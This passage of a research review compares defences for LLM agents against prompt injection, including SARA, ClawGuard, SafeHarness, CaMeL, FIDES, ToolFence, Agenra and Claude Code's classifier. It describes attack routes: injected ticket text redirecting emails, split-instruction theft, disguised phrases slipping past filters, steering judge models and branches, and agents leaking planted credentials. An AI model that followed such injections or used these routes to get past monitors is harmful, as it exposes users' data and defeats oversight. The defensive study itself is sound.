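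3. From then on, SARA reviews every call with a real effect, such as sending an email. It reviews a call that only reads data if an earlier result suggested that tool and the arguments do not follow from the user's request.
4. A call passes the review only if it fits the contract, relies on information from earlier authorised calls, and has a legitimate source for each argument.
5. If the call fails, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

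Only the user's request can authorise an address that first appeared in a suggestion, even if a later tool result repeats the address.

The researchers ran SARA on two benchmarks, AgentDojo (3,528 attacks) and AgentDyn (5,202 attacks), whose tasks depend more on information that the agent finds along the way. An attack counted as successful only if the harm took effect, so the success rates are execution rates:

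| Model and benchmark | Attack success without SARA | Attack success with SARA | Harmless tasks completed without SARA | Harmless tasks completed with SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% | 0.06% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% | 0.17% | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% | 0.62% | 87.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% | 0.63% | 79.0% | 67.1% |

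In the first row, the number of successful attacks fell from about 557 to 2. If every attempt succeeded without SARA, and SARA did not change how often the models attempted harm, then SARA blocked between 98.0% and 99.6% of the attempts.

This is a rough estimate because the study doesn't count proposed or blocked calls. An attempt can also fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent, only 4.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without SARA, largely because the model made so many tool errors that its runs often failed before any harm occurred. With SARA on, 1.6% succeeded, the highest rate among the six models on that benchmark.

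The study doesn't count wrongly blocked calls either. The 6-to-12-point fall in completed harmless tasks includes false blocks the agent failed to work around, but not those it recovered from. During attacks, SARA raised GPT-4o-mini's task completion on AgentDojo from 56.0% to 63.4%. SARA also roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

When SARA ran without its veto on arguments, attack success with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.06% to 2.49% on AgentDojo. This fits the finding in *MCPTox* that attacks changing a single argument worked best. Removing the record of earlier authorised calls did not raise attack success, but task completion during attacks fell by 10 to 13 points because the check could no longer trace a file identifier to a legitimate search.

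SARA uses language models to write the contract, read the tool results and review the calls, so an attacker's text can reach the check. The attacks used four fixed wordings aimed at the agent, so the results don't show how well SARA would resist text aimed at its reviewer.

### Taking forbidden tools off the list

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested a simpler check, a proxy between the agent and its MCP tools. Every tool has a label such as "payments" or "analytics", and a policy file lists the labels each agent's role may use. When the agent requests its list of tools, the proxy returns only the permitted ones.

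The test used 200 tasks designed to draw an agent towards a forbidden tool. In one of them, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, with the permitted ones listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
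|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The second column gives the rates for models instructed not to use the forbidden tools. The first column gives the rates for models without that instruction, although the paper's abstract describes them as having it.

Even those rates may overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because the test forced the model to choose a tool and so prevented it from refusing. In a second test, which let the model decline to choose a tool, Haiku made no call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. The two tests used different requests, but the result suggests that forcing a choice accounted for some of Haiku's 11.5%.

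The violation rate was 0% because a violation means choosing a tool outside the permitted list, and the model could choose only from that list. Any model would score 0% on any set of tasks, so the 200 tasks confirm only that the filter's code works.

The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case the model invents a tool name or takes one from an injection. The 0% result does not test this check or cover harm done with permitted tools. In the second test, Llama still called a permitted tool for 71% of the requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Uppala also assumes that the tool registry is sound, which excludes malicious descriptions like those in GhostSplice.

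Compared with listing the permitted tools in the prompt, filtering the tool list raised Llama's success on legitimate requests from 77.9% to 82.1% but cut Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy did not deny any legitimate call, so the changes came from how the models chose among a different set of tools.

Hiding tools doesn't help when the leak comes through a tool that the agent needs. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied agents that exchange trade documents between companies under data-sharing contracts. Agents leaked protected data in 56 of 219 hostile trials with only instructions in the prompt, and in 54 with tool filtering.

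Lee and Lee then moved the contract's rule into code that removes protected fields before the model receives the data. With prompt instructions, protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases, and with the code they reached it in none. This zero also follows from the design, since a model can't reveal a field it never received. But the code recognised protected data only by field name, so protected values that appeared outside the named fields reached the model in all seven cases.

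### Where the rules come from

Lee and Lee cite Progent, a system for controlling agents' privileges in which the developer writes the policy that the checks enforce. This policy doesn't depend on the agent's model, but the developer has to anticipate what each task will need.

Jin and colleagues divide this work in their harness, Agentao, which combines rules from several sources in a fixed order:

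1. Deny any call that a built-in safety list forbids.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that can change something.
3. Apply the deny rules set for this particular run.
4. Apply the rules of the application that contains the agent. The first match decides.
5. Apply the rules of the current mode. One mode, for example, allows edits to project files but asks before broad network access.
6. If no rule has matched, ask the user if the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

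The order prevents a broad permission at step 4 from overriding a denial at steps 1 to 3. Jin and colleagues intend the harness to block ambiguous cases ("fail closed"), but the last step lets an unmarked tool run whenever no rule matches.

One of their examples is a customer-support agent that may send a reply without approval if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. Fixed code enforces this rule, but the model supplies the number, so an attacker who can get the model to send a harmful reply can probably also get it to report high confidence. Cline's automatic approval has the same weakness.

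Jin and colleagues did not measure attack success or utility. However, Agentao logs a permission decision for every proposed call and the start and end of every call that runs, so researchers could calculate the attempt rate and the execution rate from these logs.

### Rules drafted from the user's request

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWGUARD*, have the agent's own model draft rules for each task. Their system, ClawGuard, works as follows:

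1. The company that operates the agent sets base rules, which deny access to stored credentials, for example. No task rule can override them.
2. Before the agent uses any tool, its model reads the user's request and lists the commands, files and network addresses that the task should and should not involve.
3. The user reviews the list and can change it.
4. When the agent proposes a call, fixed code removes recognisable secrets, such as access keys, from the arguments. It then compares the command, file path and network address with the rules. A match with a deny rule blocks the call, and anything that no rule covers goes to the user.

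Suppose a user asks for a summary of some blog posts, and one post contains an instruction to upload the user's private login key. The model has already drafted its rules, so the post cannot change them. If the agent proposes the upload, ClawGuard blocks it both because the task doesn't need shell commands and because the base rules protect the key's folder.

Tool descriptions may be an exception, because the model may already have them when it drafts the rules. The user's review would then be the main safeguard against a malicious description.

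Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on six benchmarks. On the three where attacks in web pages and documents were the threat, at most 6.2% succeeded against any undefended model, and fewer than 1% succeeded with ClawGuard. The other three were harder. The table gives average attack success over the five models:

| Benchmark | Source of the attack | Without ClawGuard | With ClawGuard |
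|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPTox* | Tool descriptions | 37.9% | 10.5% |
| *MCP Security Bench* | Several MCP channels | 23.4% | 5.4% |
| SkillInject | "Skills", instruction files that add abilities to an agent | 34.3% | 8.3% |

Zhao and colleagues also report a "refusal rate" that counts both the model's refusals and ClawGuard's blocks. With GPT-5.4 on *MCP Security Bench*, this rate rose from 17% to 49% when they added ClawGuard, although only 0.7% of the attacks had succeeded without it. Most of the additional refusals and blocks therefore occurred in trials where the attack would have failed anyway, so counting blocked calls can greatly overstate how much harm a check prevents.

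Agents kept 87.4% of their original performance on harmless tasks when the user rejected every request for approval, and 95.1% when the user could approve up to three requests per task. The user also rejected every request in the attack tests, so only the 87.4% figure can be compared with the attack results above. A user who approves requests to get work done might also approve a harmful one.

Some attacks succeeded without a forbidden call. One skill told the agent to give environmentally friendly websites a high score when reviewing them. The agent used only the files and tools the task required, and the harm was in its review. ClawGuard also worked less well with weaker models, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to less precise rules.

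### Several layers, with a model for unclear cases

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, use fixed rules for clear cases and a judge model for the rest. SafeHarness has four layers:

- **Incoming text.** A filter strips hidden characters and searches for known attack phrases. If it finds one, a judge model keeps the facts in the text and removes the commands.
- **Privileges.** Fixed code checks whether the proposed tool's risk level is currently allowed and whether the agent has used up its permitted number of calls. It also checks that the tool's description has not changed since registration.
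- **Risk of the call.** Fixed rules score the tool and its arguments. Low-scoring calls run, high-scoring calls do not, and the judge model decides the rest. If the judge is uncertain, a second prompt has it consider whether the user's request or an injection more likely caused the call.
- **Recovery.** After detecting an attack, the harness restores an earlier saved state and withdraws the riskiest tools. It returns them after a series of safe steps.

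The description check would catch a switch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, but not a description that was malicious from the start.

The researchers tested two modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 in three simulated harnesses. SafeHarness lowered attack success by 16 to 25 percentage points, but between 20% and 38% of attacks still succeeded. In the basic tool loop without reasoning, the attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 26.4%. A safety policy in the system prompt, with no other defence, lowered it to 38.7%, which is almost half the reduction that SafeHarness achieved.

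Task completion stayed near 95% in the basic loop. In a harness where a second agent criticises each action, it fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. Some of that fall may be desirable, because the agent should refuse many of the benchmark's tasks.

These attack rates can't be compared with SARA's. In each setting, the attack success rate and the share of attacked tasks completed safely add up to almost the completion rate. So an attack seems to count as successful whenever the agent acts unsafely, even if the original task was already dangerous and the injection made no difference.

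SafeHarness blocked 1,152 actions over about 1,200 runs in the basic loop, or roughly one per run. Lin and colleagues do not separate harmful actions from legitimate ones in that count, so it does not show how often the agent attempted harmful actions.

### Fixed rules and persuadable judges

A model can enter a permission check by writing its rules or by applying them:

| System | Who or what writes the rules | What decides on each call |
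|---|---|---|
| Uppala's proxy | An administrator | Fixed code |
| Agentao | Its developers, the application's developer and the user | Fixed code, sometimes using values from the model |
| ClawGuard | The operator and the agent's model, with the user's approval | Fixed code |
| SafeHarness | Its developers and the operator | Fixed code, with a judge model for unclear calls |
| SARA | A model, using the user's request | A model |

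When the SARA researchers ran ClawGuard on their own benchmarks, between 4.3% and 7.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with at most 0.63% for SARA. In theory, ClawGuard's fixed code should have the advantage because an attacker cannot persuade it. ClawGuard completed slightly more harmless tasks than SARA on AgentDojo and slightly fewer on AgentDyn.

ClawGuard had stopped every AgentDojo attack in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but those tests used newer models that rarely followed the injections even without it. The older models in the SARA tests were easier to mislead and may also have drafted poorer rules. SARA could evaluate a recipient in the context of the task, whereas ClawGuard could only check the call against a list drafted before the agent had any results.

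A judge that can be persuaded can therefore still work better than fixed code against a fixed set of attacks. It may lose that advantage when an attacker studies the check and writes text to persuade the judge. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to SafeHarness's detection methods remain an unsolved problem, and the SARA experiment did not include such attackers either.

Letting a model write the rules creates a different risk. Lee and Lee argue that an agent may draft a policy but should never be able to put it into force, because it would then control the rules that bind it. But human approval may miss important changes. Lee and Lee made 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement and calculated how each would affect 344,512 possible requests. Six edits changed only a field's sensitivity class. All six changed what the agreement permitted, but an automatic reviewer that compared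 policy texts passed them because the policy's wording was the same. For the office assistant, relabelling the payroll file from "confidential" to "internal" could have the same effect as deleting a rule about confidential files.

Fixed code is also easy to evade if it judges text instead of actions. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) tested a wrapper that searches prompts for suspicious phrases, adds safety instructions, marks untrusted text as data and replaces some risky answers, but does not check tool calls. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the wrapper reduced successful injections from 8.0% to 0%.

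That trial had only 25 injection items, so 8.0% corresponds to an average of two items per run. When the researchers compared results item by item, they found no statistically significant before-and-after differences. With the exact test they used, at least six items would have to improve to reach the usual 5% threshold, even if none got worse. In a later test of six models, marking untrusted text as data was enough to eliminate successful injections.

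The phrase search was much less reliable. It flagged 38.7% of attack prompts in their original form, but only 0.4% after simple disguises such as replacing letters with similar-looking digits. When a prompt raised no flag, the wrapper told the model that no harm had been detected. On disguised attacks, this message raised the share of harmful tool tasks that Claude Haiku 5.5 completed from 0% without the wrapper to 16% with it. Khan and colleagues removed this effect by rewording the instruction, but the agents then refused more harmless tasks.

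### What the results imply for split instructions

None of these experiments tested an instruction split into fragments that are harmless when read alone. SafeHarness's combined attack used several channels at once, but each channel carried a complete harmful text. Zhao and colleagues mention that attackers can build up a command over several steps, but they did not test this separately.

In 50 of Uppala's tasks, a harmless first request leads to a forbidden second step. With no guidance, models chose the forbidden tool in 34% to 38% of these tasks, less often than in any other category. This is weak evidence that splitting makes an attack less effective, because the test may have recorded only the model's first choice. In that case, a model that began with the harmless step would have passed before it reached the forbidden one.

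The results for fixed rules should also hold when a split instruction leads to the same call. ClawGuard's base rules would stop an agent from opening a protected key folder however the instruction arrived. They might not stop the rest of the GhostSplice theft. A coding agent usually needs to read the project's source code, so the task rules would allow that. If the rules also allowed calls to the attacker's tool, ClawGuard might remove a recognisable access key from the code but still let the agent send the code.

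SARA's results are less likely to carry over. SARA examines each tool result separately and begins a full review only when one of them suggests an action. A fragment that only assigns files to the fields of a form might not count as a suggestion. SARA also trusts tool definitions, where GhostSplice places the other fragment. If neither fragment triggers the review, the harmful call runs without one, and SARA's high block rate no longer applies. The researchers also tested SARA without this detection step, but that version still reviewed every call with a real effect, so the test doesn't show what would happen if detection missed both fragments.

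SafeHarness's text filter has the same difficulty with fragments, but its later layers inspect the finished call. If the fixed rules give that call a low score, it runs immediately, without being checked by the judge model. Even when the judge does check the call, it may not help much, since the veto agent in the earlier test of tasks split across sessions made almost no difference.

A user can also get around checks that consider one call at a time by splitting a harmful task into permitted actions. Lee and Lee think this is probably the most important threat to their design, which does not address it. They suggest limiting how much sensitive data an agent can access over a session, which would require the check to keep a record of earlier calls.

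## Experiments with checks that follow data and past actions

A check that examines each call separately can allow every step of a leak, as it did when a permitted ticket search sent salaries outside the company. To catch such a leak, a check has to record where data came from or what the agent has already done. Several systems now do this, and researchers have measured both how well they protect data and how much useful work they prevent.

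### Leaks without an attacker

Agents carry secrets from one tool to another even when nobody is attacking them. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) connected five models to eight trusted MCP servers, including a file system, a database, a web browser and a command shell. They planted realistic fake credentials in the workspace and ran 147 tasks, such as copying a project, writing a report on it or saving the contents of an admin page. They counted a run as a leak if the agent read a credential and copied it exactly to somewhere it did not belong. A program detected leaks mainly by searching the arguments of later tool calls for the planted strings.

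In some tasks, the user told the agent to copy everything, so it could not comply without leaking credentials. GPT-5.4 copied them in 81% of those runs. In the other tasks, the agent could have left the credentials out of its summary, report or script, and leak rates ranged from 11.5% for GPT-5.2 to 41.3% for MiniMax-M2.7, which also completed the most tasks. The type of task predicted leaks better than the model did. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in 74.4% of runs that saved data from a web page but in only 2.6% of runs that turned files into documentation.

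No outsider received anything in these tests, so the rates do not measure theft. They also leave out any secret that an agent reworded or encoded. But the tests show why the defences covered so far can do little in such cases. The request is legitimate, so the model has no reason to refuse, and a rule that checks each call separately can't forbid reading or writing because the task needs both.

Better instructions helped some models much more than others. Detailed rules with examples cut GPT-5.4's avoidable leaks from 13.9% to 0.3%. The same rules cut MiniMax-M2.7's leaks of both kinds only from 50.9% to 26.9%. Li, Sun and colleagues also tried a guard outside the model that tracked credentials and blocked calls that would write them elsewhere. In 39 pairs of browser tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, leaks fell from 79.5% to 51.3% without a drop in task completion. The two halves of that trial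 ran on different versions of the test code, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Provenance labels at work

A provenance label records the source of a piece of data, whatever words the data contains. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts: whether the source is trusted, and who may read the data. For the office assistant, the labels might be:

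| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Yes | Anyone |
| A ticket's "account manager" field, which only staff can edit | Yes | All staff |
| A ticket's text, which the customer wrote | No | All staff |
| The payroll file | Yes | The payroll team |

When the agent combines data, the harness combines the labels. The result is trusted only if every input is trusted, and only people who may read every input may read it:

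(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

A summary based on both the ticket text and the payroll file would therefore be untrusted, and only the payroll team could receive it.

Suppose the policy for email requires a trusted recipient address, and requires that the recipient be a permitted reader of the message. An attack on the assistant would then go as follows:

1. The employee asks for a summary of a customer's tickets, to go to the account manager.
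2. The assistant fetches the tickets. The text of one defines "the review desk" as an outside address, and the text of another asks for summaries to go to the review desk.
3. The model connects the two and proposes an email to the outside address.
4. The address came from ticket text, so its label is "untrusted". The check denies the email.
5. The model tries again with the address in the "account manager" field. That address is trusted and its owner may read the tickets, so the check allows the email.

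The attacker could have spread the address and the request over twenty tickets with the same result. A value is trusted only if every source it depends on is trusted, so adding untrusted fragments can never make it trusted. An attacker gains from splitting only if some fragments come from a source wrongly labelled as trusted, or if the harness loses track of a source.

The readers part of the label stops the leak through the ticket search. Whoever runs the ticket server is not on the payroll team, so the check denies any search that contains data from the payroll file, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. This rule is stricter than a ban on revealing salaries. By Schneider's theorem, no monitor of a single run can enforce that ban exactly.

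Steps 4 and 5 assume the harness knows which source the model took the address from. In an ordinary agent it doesn't, because the model has read everything in one context and any of it may have influenced the output. Giving each output the combined label of the whole context is safe, but then a single ticket makes every later call untrusted, and the check also blocks the legitimate email in step 5. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls.

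### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL is a 2025 system from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of very little progress. It has three parts, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes them:

- A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program that sets out the tool calls.
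- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs. It has no tools, and its answers go into the program's variables instead of back to the planner.
- An interpreter runs the program, makes the calls and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, it applies the policies to the arguments and their tags.

A simplified plan for the office assistant might be:

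```
ticket  = find_ticket(customer)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", ticket.text)
send_email(to = ticket.account_manager, body = summary)
```

The planner finishes this program before any ticket is fetched, so nothing in a ticket can add a fourth line. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee control flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

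The guarantee doesn't cover the values that pass through the program. A ticket can still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary. If the plan contains a choice, such as "if the ticket is urgent, email the director", the ticket's author can also influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer through its screen, using fake cookie notices that led the agent to a malicious site.

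CaMeL relies on its policies to catch bad values, but those policies can also block good ones. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The email contains an injection, but the agent still sends the correct message. Because the address keeps its "untrusted" label, a policy that accepted only trusted recipients would have blocked that message.

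Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, describes its effect on utility in the AgentDojo benchmark as comparatively modest. Developers of rival defences measured a larger loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), no attacks succeeded against CaMeL either, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 66.3% to 43.1% with Qwen3-max. These figures may overstate the loss because rivals have little incentive to tune CaMeL well, although both tests found a loss using different code.

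CaMeL is also slow. Li, Cao and Xiao found that it took 12.95 times as long to run as an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text with CaMeL.

Planning in advance is harder when the agent can't predict what it will encounter. Foerster and colleagues' plans for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run. Their version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

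### FIDES hides untrusted results

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner continue step by step. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The office assistant's planner could read the "account manager" field but not the ticket text, though it could still pass that text to another tool or ask a quarantined model to summarise it.

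Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text to choose its next step. It can then query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy can accept a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction. Several such answers would carry several bits, so a policy that allows them must also limit how far they can steer the agent.

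Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and the benchmark's strongest standard attack. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. With its policy checks off, FIDES reduced that number to 21 by hiding the text, and turning the checks on reduced it to zero.

The zero excludes three successes that AgentDojo recorded against the full system. Costa and colleagues discounted these after inspecting them. One reason they gave for discounting a success was that the policy permitted the action, as with certain Slack messages. They had also labelled a field as untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so its labels would be less accurate.

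The share of harmless tasks that the agents completed was as follows:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 points more tasks than the ordinary agent when both were under the same checks. For a company that has no checks now, adopting FIDES would lower completion by 34 points. Part of that loss came from GPT-4o, which often confused variables or called tools it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

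FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that along any given sequence of steps, secret data can't change what the agent writes to places an attacker can see. The attacker might still learn something from which steps the agent takes, or from their timing. Costa and colleagues considered preventing leaks through the choice of steps too, but that would mean blocking nearly every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

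### ToolFence ties each argument to a source

The label "untrusted" is too crude for some tasks. If a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the agent has to get the recipient's name from a document that somebody else wrote. The check should accept the recipient named in that bill and reject one named in any other message.

ToolFence does this with a contract for each task. A language model that sees only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools writes the contract. The contract states which tools the agent may use, how many times, and where each sensitive argument must come from. An argument may have to match a value in the request or a named field in a named tool's result. Fixed code then compares every tool call with the contract. If the agent needs a step that the contract omits, a separate model reviews the request and can add a permission.

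On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero. Completion of harmless tasks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%, but tasks took 1.63 times as long. The argument rules provided most of the protection. In a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. The model that adds permissions mainly helped the agent complete tasks. Without it, task completion during attacks fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

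Li, Cao and Xiao also used AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks are more like a split instruction than any in the earlier experiments with permission checks. The attacker spreads the injection across several records, and the harmful step seems reasonable only after the agent has followed a series of legitimate leads.

| Defence, with Qwen3-max | Attack success on AgentDojo | Attack success on AgentLAB |
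|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 29.4% |

Both defences stopped more than half of these attacks, but neither came close to its perfect score on AgentDojo. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that an attacker can make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the work, and ToolFence's reviewing model may then approve too broad a permission. The fixed code still enforces the contract, but the fragments have led the model to make that contract too broad. CaMeL has no reviewing model, and an injection can't add calls to its plan, so the attacks that succeeded against it presumably worked through values or branches that its policies did not cover.

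ToolFence has no security proof comparable to those for FIDES. Its fixed code ensures that each call matches the contract, but a model's interpretation of the request determines what the contract contains.

### Agenra counts what has already happened

Labels can't express a rule such as "send the report once", because a second email would have the same recipient, text and labels as the first. Agenra, the system by Shivakumar and colleagues, keeps a record of earlier calls, so its decision can change when a call is repeated.

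In the report-sending example, the policy requires the text to come from a clean-up tool that keeps only the public parts, and the address of the recipient, Alice, to come from a particular directory lookup. No address is valid until the lookup succeeds. If a second lookup returns a different address, Agenra rejects both for the rest of the task. The policy also allows only one attempt to send the email. Agenra uses up that permission before the email goes out, so the agent can't send again after an error.

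The core of the monitor is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Shivakumar and colleagues proved that if the check allows a call, each argument covered by an origin rule came from the required tool. They also proved that confidential data can't reach an outside recipient unless it has passed through an approved release step. The second proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the system tracks every dependency. It doesn't cover leaks through timing or through a clean-up tool that fails to remove secrets.

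In trials with an earlier policy, attacks made an unguarded Qwen agent send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced that to none, as did a simpler, hand-written guard. With or without a guard, Qwen completed all 5 tasks when it was not attacked, but only 5 of 20 when it was. Agenra therefore prevented the leak but did not get the report to Alice any more often. In trials with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those runs could not show a benefit. The checks took at most about 3 milliseconds for a workflow of three to five calls, excluding the model's running time.

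When a policy counts calls, a developer who changes it can easily block a workflow that it used to allow. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and a developer widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, though it can delete A a second time. Agenra can check a change for lost workflows before a developer installs it. In a set of 51 changes, it approved all 21 that kept every workflow and none of the 30 that lost one. Its approval doesn't establish that a change is safe, since a change that allows a second email also keeps every existing workflow.

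### What the systems take on trust

The guarantees depend on several things that no proof in these papers covers:

- **Tool schemas and descriptions.** FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, but GhostSplice puts half of its instruction in one. ToolFence writes its contracts from a reviewed list of tools, which helps only if somebody reviews it properly. In one of Agenra's tests, the developers had registered a tool with fewer effects than it really had, and the monitor allowed a deletion it didn't know about.
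- **Source labels.** A compromised directory can supply a wrong address with a "trusted" label. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely.
- **Approvals.** Agenra can require a person's approval of one exact call, and an edited message needs a new approval. This closes the gap in Dongol's example of an approval that covered the wrong email.
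- **The dispatch path.** Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor apply here too, and Agenra's proofs don't cover the Python code that passes calls to the tools.

If the labels are right, they should stop the GhostSplice theft even though one fragment arrives in a trusted description. The label on the developer's private key would exclude the attacker's server as a reader, so the check would deny the call that carries the key. This works only if the harness treats every call to an outside server as a message to whoever runs that server. None of these evaluations tested GhostSplice.

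### Whether strict tracking blocks too much work

The main objection to these systems is that they prevent useful work and need policies that few developers will write. The tests support the first part for the stricter designs:

| System and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | 12.95 times the running time |
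| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84.3% → 50.0% | Extra model calls |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.63 times the running time |
| Agenra, Qwen | 15 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | A few milliseconds per workflow |

The first three rows come from AgentDojo. The last comes from a single report-sending task, so Agenra's perfect completion rate is little evidence of how it would perform on other tasks.

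Defenders of strict tracking reply that better planning models will reduce the loss, and the results with o1 support them. With both agents using that model, FIDES with its policy checks off completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, so a capable model can work well even when some text is hidden from it. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o or o1.

However, a better planner can't remove the loss that the policy causes. Costa and colleagues classified over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as data-dependent, meaning the agent must read something before it can know what to do. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The check is designed to block these tasks, because a genuine bill and a forged one can have the same label. ToolFence completes more of this work by letting a model decide which sources the user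 meant, but the AgentLAB attacks exploited that kind of flexibility.

There is less evidence on writing policies. Costa and colleagues covered all four AgentDojo environments with three general policies, which suggests that developers need not write many rules. They still had to write code that labels what each tool returns. Agenra's policy for sending one report takes 37 lines, and even experts left gaps in it. Shivakumar and colleagues required the text to come from the clean-up tool, but an agent could still run an attacker's text through that tool and send the result. Closing this gap took another rule. They have not studied how easily other developers could write such policies.

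Tools for applying labels are becoming easier to get. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. FIDES passes labels along automatically and checks policies before a sensitive tool runs. Developers still have to decide which sources to trust and which actions to protect.

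## What is known from agents in use

Claude Code and Codex use simpler checks than the systems that track data. They combine written rules, limits set by the operating system, and a person or another model that reviews the remaining calls. Anthropic and OpenAI have documented these checks in detail and published figures on how well the reviewers perform. There is much less evidence about attacks on agents in ordinary use.

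### How Claude Code decides

In August 2026, a second model replaced the user as the usual reviewer in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) introduced the change for the Pro, Max and Team plans, and it now applies to interactive sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, a proposed call in auto mode goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the call with the deny, ask and allow rules. A match usually settles the matter, but auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
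2. Most read-only actions and edits to ordinary files in the project folder go ahead.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, called the classifier, which approves or blocks it. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the call.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

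Fixed code carries out the first two steps, and the third depends on a model's judgement. When Claude Code queries the classifier itself, it sends the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier calls, but leaves out tool results. A fragment in a support ticket therefore can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier compares the finished call with what the user requested, which should help against split instructions. An attacker may still influence the classifier through words that the agent copies into its calls.

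If a user tells Claude Code not to publish anything, the classifier will block matching actions. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long session. For anyone who needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule instead of relying on the classifier's judgement.

Users can also install hooks, which run before a call and can block it. A hook can be a prompt to a language model instead of fixed code, according to the official definition quoted in Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*. A hook cannot override a deny rule by approving a call. Anthropic documents one exception to deny rules. An installed extension called a "mod" can approve a call that a deny rule would block, unless an organisation manages the settings or the user has signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

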